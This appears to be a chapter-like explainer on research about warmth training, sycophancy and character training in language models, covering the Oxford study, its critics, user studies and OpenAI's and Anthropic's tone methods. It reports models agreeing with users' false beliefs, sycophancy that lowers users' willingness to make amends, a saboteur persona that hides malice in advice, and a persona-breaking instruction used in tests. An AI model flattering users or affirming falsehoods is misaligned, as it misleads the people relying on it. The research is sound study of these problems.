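*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the best-known test of how warmth affects accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's answers in a warmer style. They then used SFT to train five models on the rewrites: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

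An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the rewriting instructions. The researchers told GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, with empathy, reassurance, informal language and an inclusive "we". It had to keep every factual detail, add little length and avoid emojis. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewrites against the originals.

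To measure warmth, they used an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable a text is after different introductions:

warmth = ln P(text, after "My friend said") − ln P(text, after "The stranger said")

The full measure also uses words such as "mentor" and "enemy". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

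The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers also added sentences in which the user expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the model, said how much was at stake or suggested a wrong answer. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the main analysis covers 439,792 of them. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong than the originals.

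| Questions | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| Average for plain questions | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase for plain questions is 7.4 points, so that range can only describe some models and conditions. The press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the range as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different measure. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, 10% more mistakes brings it to 22%, but 10 percentage points more brings it to 30%. In relative terms, the warm models' errors rose by about 60% on average,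 partly because some of the original error rates were very low.

Warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with false beliefs, an often-quoted relative figure that corresponds to the 11-point absolute difference in the table. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and says they think he did. The original model's answer is no, with an explanation that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm model's answer includes an invitation to explore this "intriguing piece of history together" and a claim that declassified American documents support the idea.

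Sadness widened the gap between warm and original models by 60%, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. A developer who tested a warm model only on plain questions would therefore miss much of the problem. People who turn to a chatbot when they are upset may get its least reliable answers.

### What the cold models control for

Any further training can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons.

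This is good evidence that neither the conversations nor the retraining itself caused the errors. It also makes it less likely that the errors came from facts GPT-4o corrupted while making the answers warmer. According to the 2025 version, the cold answers were made by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so a fact lost in the first rewriting would probably be missing from the cold set too.

The cold-trained models are an imperfect control. The researchers acknowledge that cold answers differ from warm ones in more than warmth. Cold training may also have changed the models less, because a concise, factual style may be closer to how they already answered factual questions. GPT-4o's cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm one because training was otherwise unstable.

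Other checks support the same conclusion. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice test. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to produce more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

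### Why would warmth bring errors with it?

The training was supervised, so the models became less accurate without any reward for warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and lower accuracy may be linked because, in conversation, people soften hard truths and avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort. A model that learns to predict such text learns these habits along with the warmth.

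Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that in the text a model learned from, warm replies go along with a mistaken claim 30% of the time and cool replies 10% of the time. If 20% of the model's replies are warm, it goes along with 14% of mistaken claims. If training then makes 90% of its replies warm and changes nothing else, that figure rises to 28%, even when every training example is accurate.

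Another possibility is that the models learned more than tone from the examples. The instructions asked GPT-4o to validate users' feelings and reassure them, which can affect what an answer says as well as how it is phrased. A model could easily extend validation from feelings to beliefs. One warm model treated a question about whether vegetarian foods commonly contain hidden meat as a worry to take seriously. It said it was glad the user had raised something so important, then wrongly said that many of these foods sometimes contain meat.

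Earlier rewards may also have contributed, because all five models had already gone through post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which showed that human preference data can reward answers for matching a user's views, even when that makes them less truthful. If rewards based on human ratings had taught these models to put harmony before correctness, the warm examples may have brought out that tendency.

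Researchers could test whether preference tuning causes the accuracy loss by giving the same warmth training to an open model's checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. If the earlier checkpoint lost as much accuracy, the model's own preference tuning could not be the cause. The test would not rule out rewards altogether, because the model's SFT examples might have come from assistants trained on preferences.

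### Is warmth really to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the retraining itself causes most of these declines. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations from the same source. One version of each model was trained on the original answers, one on warm rewrites, and one on rewrites whose tone depended on the topic. The version trained on the original answers is a control that the Oxford study lacked. The table averages the three models' scores.

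| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Empathy in counselling (mean score) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on warm answers made the models much more empathetic and lowered their accuracy on the three factual tests no more than training on the original answers did. So for small models trained on this much data, a fall in accuracy after warmth training is weak evidence that warmth caused it.

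This doesn't overturn the Oxford result, though. The Oxford study's cold models mostly kept their accuracy, and they were much larger than the newer study's models and learned from about a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, while Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had models write their own answers. A model that only has to pick an option has little chance to soften a correction, and the Oxford models did well on multiple-choice questions too. The newer study also could not easily detect an increase in sycophancy, because before any training its models gave non-sycophantic answers only 4–6% of the time on its sycophancy test and so had almost no room to get worse.

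Some of the critics' own results count against warmth. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62% when they gave it the Oxford study's warm instructions without retraining it, so retraining can't explain the drop. But the same instructions raised the small Llama's score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt helped it reason. They also halved its score in medical reasoning. The effect of a warm prompt depends on the model and the task.

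GPT-4o-mini did better when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. Of the eight prompts in the study, this one gave the model its best trivia score, and it barely changed the model's mathematics performance. Shi and colleagues then tried to train this distinction into models with 4,803 new examples. The answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm where a user might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same questions with only warm answers.

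The clearest difference was on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. The three models averaged 50% before training, 35% after uniformly warm training and 52% after training with a varied tone. The test had only 125 questions, but all three models scored lower after uniformly warm training than after varied training. On medicine and common misconceptions, the uniformly warm models did as well as the others or better. The claim in the paper's abstract that warmth is not the root cause of the decline is too strong given the honesty results. The conclusion in the main text, that warmth alone doesn't explain the losses, is more careful.

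The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train one model with a reward for empathy. The model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. This was a single run on a single model, so it only suggests that rewarding warmth can cause the same harms as training on warm examples.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that developers might combine warmth and accuracy better by rewarding them together, or by training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They did not test either method. Their training data did not specifically teach models how to disagree warmly, so the results show what happens when developers add warmth without planning for this, and may overstate the loss of accuracy for those who do.

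### Do people rely more on a warm assistant?

Whether an answer helps or harms people depends on whether they believe it and act on it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer alongside each one. The answers were correct half the time, and participants could search the web. One group saw neutral answers, while the other saw the same answers reworded with emotional language and emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

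Participants in the warm group had about twice the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong. Someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from a neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting one from a warm chatbot. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.03). Agreement also seemed to rise when the chatbot was right, though not quite significantly, and warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. Warmth may simply have made people more willing to follow the chatbot. This helps them when it is right, but misleads them more often if training also makes it wrong more often.

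In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants judged a budget for flood risk with an assistant's help. Neither a warm tone nor references to their background detectably changed how much they relied on the assistant. The task was fictional, so a bad decision had no real consequences for them, and small changes in confidence may not have been enough to change a yes-or-no decision.

### Agreement matters more than tone

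Warm assistants often agree with their users, so an experiment has to vary warmth and agreement separately to tell which one affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this with 804 participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). Each participant imagined being the person most Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a personal conflict. They then read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

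When the reply took their side, participants felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the reply's quality higher, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again. A warm style by itself had no significant effect on their judgements of the conflict, their quality ratings or their wish to return. A sycophantic reply in a neutral tone was about as persuasive as a friendly one, so making an assistant sound colder would not prevent these effects.

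In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but were 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again. Some of these differences may reflect people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

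In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a neutral assistant with a sycophantic one and one that challenged users' views, giving all three the same instructions about tone. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the assistants or were in a group without AI. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt better understood, found their conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on its advice than users of the neutral one. But they didn't become more open to being wrong, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, so the harm was modest.

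Here judged helpfulness rose without any sign that the advice was better. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, participants who had used a sycophantic assistant rated its practical advice and new perspectives no higher than those who had used a neutral one, but rated it much higher for emotional support. That support may be worth having, and in some conversations it is the whole point, but a single helpfulness rating doesn't separate it from good advice.

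When 500 people tried all three assistants without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the assistant they most wanted to keep using. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often mentioned objective advice. If the other two assistants split the remaining votes evenly, people prefer the sycophantic one to either of them by odds of about 2.4 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry formula, those odds correspond to a reward gap of about 0.88, more than four times the 0.2 gap for a casual tone in the bread example. Preference tuning on choices like these would push a model towards agreement much more strongly than towards a friendly tone.

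## How do developers set a tone on purpose?

A developer who doesn't want users' momentary preferences to decide how an assistant sounds can write a description of the manner it should have. The developer can use the description to guide training, or put it in the system prompt and leave the model unchanged. Training a model towards chosen traits and a chosen manner is called character training, and some versions rely on rewards more than others.

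### How Anthropic trained Claude's character

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3. Its researchers began with a list of traits written in the first person, according to *Claude's Character* (2024). One trait was a willingness to disagree with views that seem unethical, extreme or mistaken. Another was wanting a warm relationship with users while making clear that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them.

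Claude then wrote messages a user might send that were relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself. Given the traits, Claude wrote several answers to each message and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic trained a preference model, another name for a reward model, on these rankings. Nobody outside the company rated the answers, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed Claude's behaviour and adjusted the list of traits.

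So much of the tone here still comes from a reward, but the reward is based on a written description instead of raters' general taste, which can make it much stronger. Suppose people judging overall quality choose the more curious of two answers 55% of the time, while a model asked only which answer shows more curiosity chooses it 90% of the time. The reward gaps are then 0.2 and 2.2. If 20% of the starting model's answers are of the curious kind and β is 0.5, the first gap raises their share to 27% and the second to 95%.

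These numbers are invented. Anthropic says it wanted to nudge Claude's general behaviour, not give it rules it would never deviate from. A developer with that aim would have to limit the effect of such a reward, for example with a stronger penalty or a lower weight.

Many people found Claude 3 more engaging than earlier models, and Anthropic believes this may be partly due to character training. It reports no comparison with a version of Claude 3 trained without this step. Anthropic also says that engagement wasn't the main goal, and that too strong a desire to be engaging would be a bad trait in a model.

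### The tone OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. By default, an assistant should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", courteous and interested but not stuffy. If a user writes only "Hello", OpenAI approves of "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and rejects "Yo! What's up?" followed by an emoji. The standard resembles the one for InstructGPT, whose raters had to imagine a customer assistant, but a colleague can be a little more relaxed.

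OpenAI often defines a tone by giving examples with too little of it and too much. When a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key, the approved answer opens with "That's the clever part!" and explains the method. One rejected answer gives the same explanation drily, and another describes an "intricate mathematical dance". The right tone also depends on the user. When someone is excited about getting into law school, OpenAI wants the assistant to share the excitement, and it rejects a reply that quickly turns to how much work law school is.

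Some of these defaults are easier to change than others. The professional tone is a "guideline", the lowest of five levels of authority, so a user can override it just by writing casually. Optimism and curiosity are "user" defaults, which change only in response to an explicit request.

In an earlier 2025 announcement, OpenAI described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful. The company has since updated the document several times, but it mentioned no change to the default tone for adults when it announced the December 2025 and August 2026 versions.

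OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, which describes the intended result, not the training method. Developers can use such a description to write example answers, instruct raters or score answers automatically, as Moonshot did with its rubrics for Kimi K2. The description affects a reward only if it guides ratings or scores. In a later post, OpenAI calls the document a target and does not claim that its models already meet it perfectly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow the document, including its sections on personality and style.

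### Character training in the open

Neither company has disclosed the full details of its character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version with public code, data and models. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Other personas are poetic, nonchalant, loving or sycophantic, and one is a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They trained all 11 into three small, already post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

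The first stage uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. These become the preferred answers. The rejected answers come from the small model, which answers the same questions without the constitution. The questions come from LIMA's dataset and a new collection written to bring out each trait.

Nobody compares the two answers, since the label depends only on which model wrote each one. DPO still trains the small model as if a reward favoured the preferred answers, so this stage counts as preference tuning. But the answers differ in more than the persona, and the small model may also learn GLM's habits of wording and layout. Training on answers that GLM wrote without a constitution would show how large this effect is.

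In the second stage, the partly trained model writes its own examples. It gives 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long biography in the style of Wikipedia. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, including one in which two sarcastic speakers describe in great detail what it is like to watch paint dry. The researchers then train the model on all 12,000 texts with SFT. This stage uses no reward and is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

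To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two words for traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one and adopt it without saying which. GLM then guessed the choice from the model's answer. They used 25,000 such choices to calculate ratings for about 150 traits, much as Chatbot Arena rates models. Before training, Qwen tended to give methodical and formal answers, Llama colloquial ones, and Gemma excitable ones. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution.

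Deliberate training can therefore override much of the difference in manner left by models' earlier training. The figure may exaggerate how closely the three agree, because all learned from GLM's interpretation of the constitution and GLM also judged the results. The researchers acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend checks with human raters and other judges.

The paper reports that character training had little effect on ability except in the saboteur persona, but its results show another exception in Qwen with the loving persona. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, a drop too large to be chance given standard errors of about 1.2 points. Something about Qwen's training is a more likely cause than the persona's warmth. Qwen lost almost as much with a persona meant to tell hard truths, while the loving Llama lost only half a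 point and the loving Gemma gained almost three.

### Traits inside the model

A developer can also change a model's tone by altering its internal activity while it writes, as Kirk and colleagues did to make their friendlier and colder chatbots. Lambert describes a method that starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The developer compares the model's average activity in answers with and without the trait, much as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. The difference is called a persona vector, and adding a multiple of it changes the model's behaviour:

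new activity = old activity + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, without any retraining or reward. Other researchers have combined several vectors. One project extracted ten vectors, one for each end of psychologists' "Big Five" personality dimensions.

Developers can also use persona vectors to check how training has changed a model. Suppose a developer scales a vector for warmth to length 1 and measures how far the model's answers point in that direction. If the average rises from 2 to 3.5 after the model trains on tax advice, the new data has made the model warmer, even if nobody intended it. According to Lambert, fine-tuning can cause such unwanted shifts, and steering with a negative α can counteract them afterwards.

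*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from two research programmes, one run by Anthropic, applies a similar idea to the whole assistant persona. It reports that a model's default persona corresponds to a single direction in its internal activity. This direction appears to represent both properties of the assistant and the character types it draws on. Users can push a model away from the assistant end of this direction with prompts, and some ordinary conversations cause it to drift away without anyone intending it.

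If an assistant draws on familiar character types, post-training may partly select a persona the model could already produce. This fits Askell and colleagues' finding that 14 fictional conversations were enough to make a base model polite. Anthropic has proposed a similar theory, the persona selection model. The company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, but it says human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

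That claim is about human-likeness, which is much broader than friendliness, since a rude forum poster is also human-like. Even if a model learns all of its characters in pretraining, something still has to make the polite ones more probable than the rude ones, and both examples and rewards can do that.

### Do trained tones last longer than prompted ones?

Maiya and colleagues compared system prompts, steering and character training by trying to make each model drop its persona. They used 500 prompts and eight instructions, such as one telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer according to its real identity. A separate program then judged which of the 11 personas each answer resembled.

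Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most robust on average, and using both of its stages worked better than using DPO alone.

It isn't obvious that a model should keep its tone when given such instructions. A prompted model that drops its jokes when a user asks for a natural answer is doing what the user wants. A trained model that keeps joking may be harder to manipulate, but also harder to adjust. By default, OpenAI lets users override the professional tone just by writing casually, which requires a model whose tone changes easily.

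In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and a character-trained model wrote the second answer. If it continued in the voice of the first answer, it would lose its persona. The table shows how well the program recognised the right persona in the second answer, measured by F1 score, which combines how many cases the program found with how often it was right. A perfect score is 1.

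| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on self-written examples | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

For Llama, the second stage removed about three quarters of the remaining shortfall without using any reward. The model's reflections on its own character may have helped, as the researchers suspect. But this stage also added more training, and its ten-turn conversations gave the model practice in staying in character beyond the first reply. Training on equally long conversations about other subjects would help separate these explanations.

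This test did not include prompted personas. In the closest comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that a base version of GPT-4 prompted with URIAL did much worse on follow-up questions than on first ones, while the finished GPT-4 did not. Those scores measure overall quality, and URIAL's examples contained no follow-up questions, so the result is only indirect evidence that a prompted tone fades sooner than a trained one.

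Maiya and colleagues also had GLM judge which of two answers was more coherent, given the intended persona. The table shows how often GLM chose the fully trained model's answer.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

Gemma's 57% result against prompting has a standard error of about 6 points, so the two methods may be equally good for that model. The researchers noticed that, when prompted, Gemma exaggerated its personas less than the other models did. Steering is hard to set at the right strength. For example, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic answered a question about vaccines with a long chain of hyphenated words, many in capitals.

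All three models are small, and larger ones may follow a system prompt much more reliably. None of these tests tracks a persona through a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* describes drift even in the default persona, which developers have trained far more heavily than any of these 11, so training doesn't guarantee a stable tone.

### Letting users choose

OpenAI also lets people set ChatGPT's tone. According to iAfrica, the company added base styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky in November 2025. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headings and lists, each of which can be set to "more", "default" or "less". TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* presents these controls as a response to complaints that GPT-5 lacked warmth. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* mentions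 newer complaints about the tone of the newly released GPT-5.2.

Users who want something more specific can write their own instructions. OpenAI raised the limit for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters in July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

Four controls with three options each allow 81 combinations. Training a separate model for each would be impractical, so the settings probably work mainly through instructions placed before the conversation. But developers can also use a reward to train a personality offered in a menu. The Nerdy personality had both instructions and a reward, and its habit of mentioning goblins spread to responses for users who had never selected it.

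These settings give OpenAI different evidence from thumbs-up ratings. Someone who chooses "less" warmth is stating how ChatGPT should sound in general, while someone who gives a warm answer a thumbs-up may be reacting only to that answer. The settings are also a biased measure of what people want, because people who never open the menu keep the default whether or not they like it.

### Revising the default

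OpenAI has kept changing its models' default tone since GPT-5. The table lists the main changes to its Instant models, which answer without long reasoning. The entries come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and the ChatGPT release notes.

| Date | Model | Intended change | Method OpenAI names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Supportive and grounding language for people in distress | Training, guided by mental health experts |
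| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, better at adapting its tone | System prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded | None |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases | None |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | None |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers | None |
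| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Less templated formatting, more restraint | None |

OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and more measured 19 days later. An assistant can be both, but the quick succession suggests that a good default tone is hard to find. OpenAI said the changes in the 3 March update directly reflected user feedback. It also said that problems with tone don't always show up in benchmarks, which it had learned in April 2025 when a flattering GPT-4o passed its tests.

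A reward could easily produce teasers like the ones OpenAI reduced on 16 March. Training that favoured answers that keep people in a conversation would also favour promising something surprising in the next message, much as Meta's reward for hearts favoured goodbyes. However, OpenAI does not say what caused the teasers, and a model can also pick them up from web articles or example answers.

By autumn the announcements focused more on presentation than wording. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT's ordinary chats in October 2026, it emphasised that the model could combine text with visuals and interactive tools, and use plain text when that worked best.

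For most of these updates, outsiders can't tell whether a reward was responsible. The updates of 10 February and 28 May are somewhat more likely to have involved retraining, because they applied to OpenAI's API as well as to ChatGPT. Other companies write their own instructions when they build products on the API, so a new ChatGPT system prompt would not normally change the model's tone there. But the Model Spec says that OpenAI may also insert its own system messages, and that developers may not know about them. Even if OpenAI did retrain the models, it could have changed the example answers, the rewards or both.
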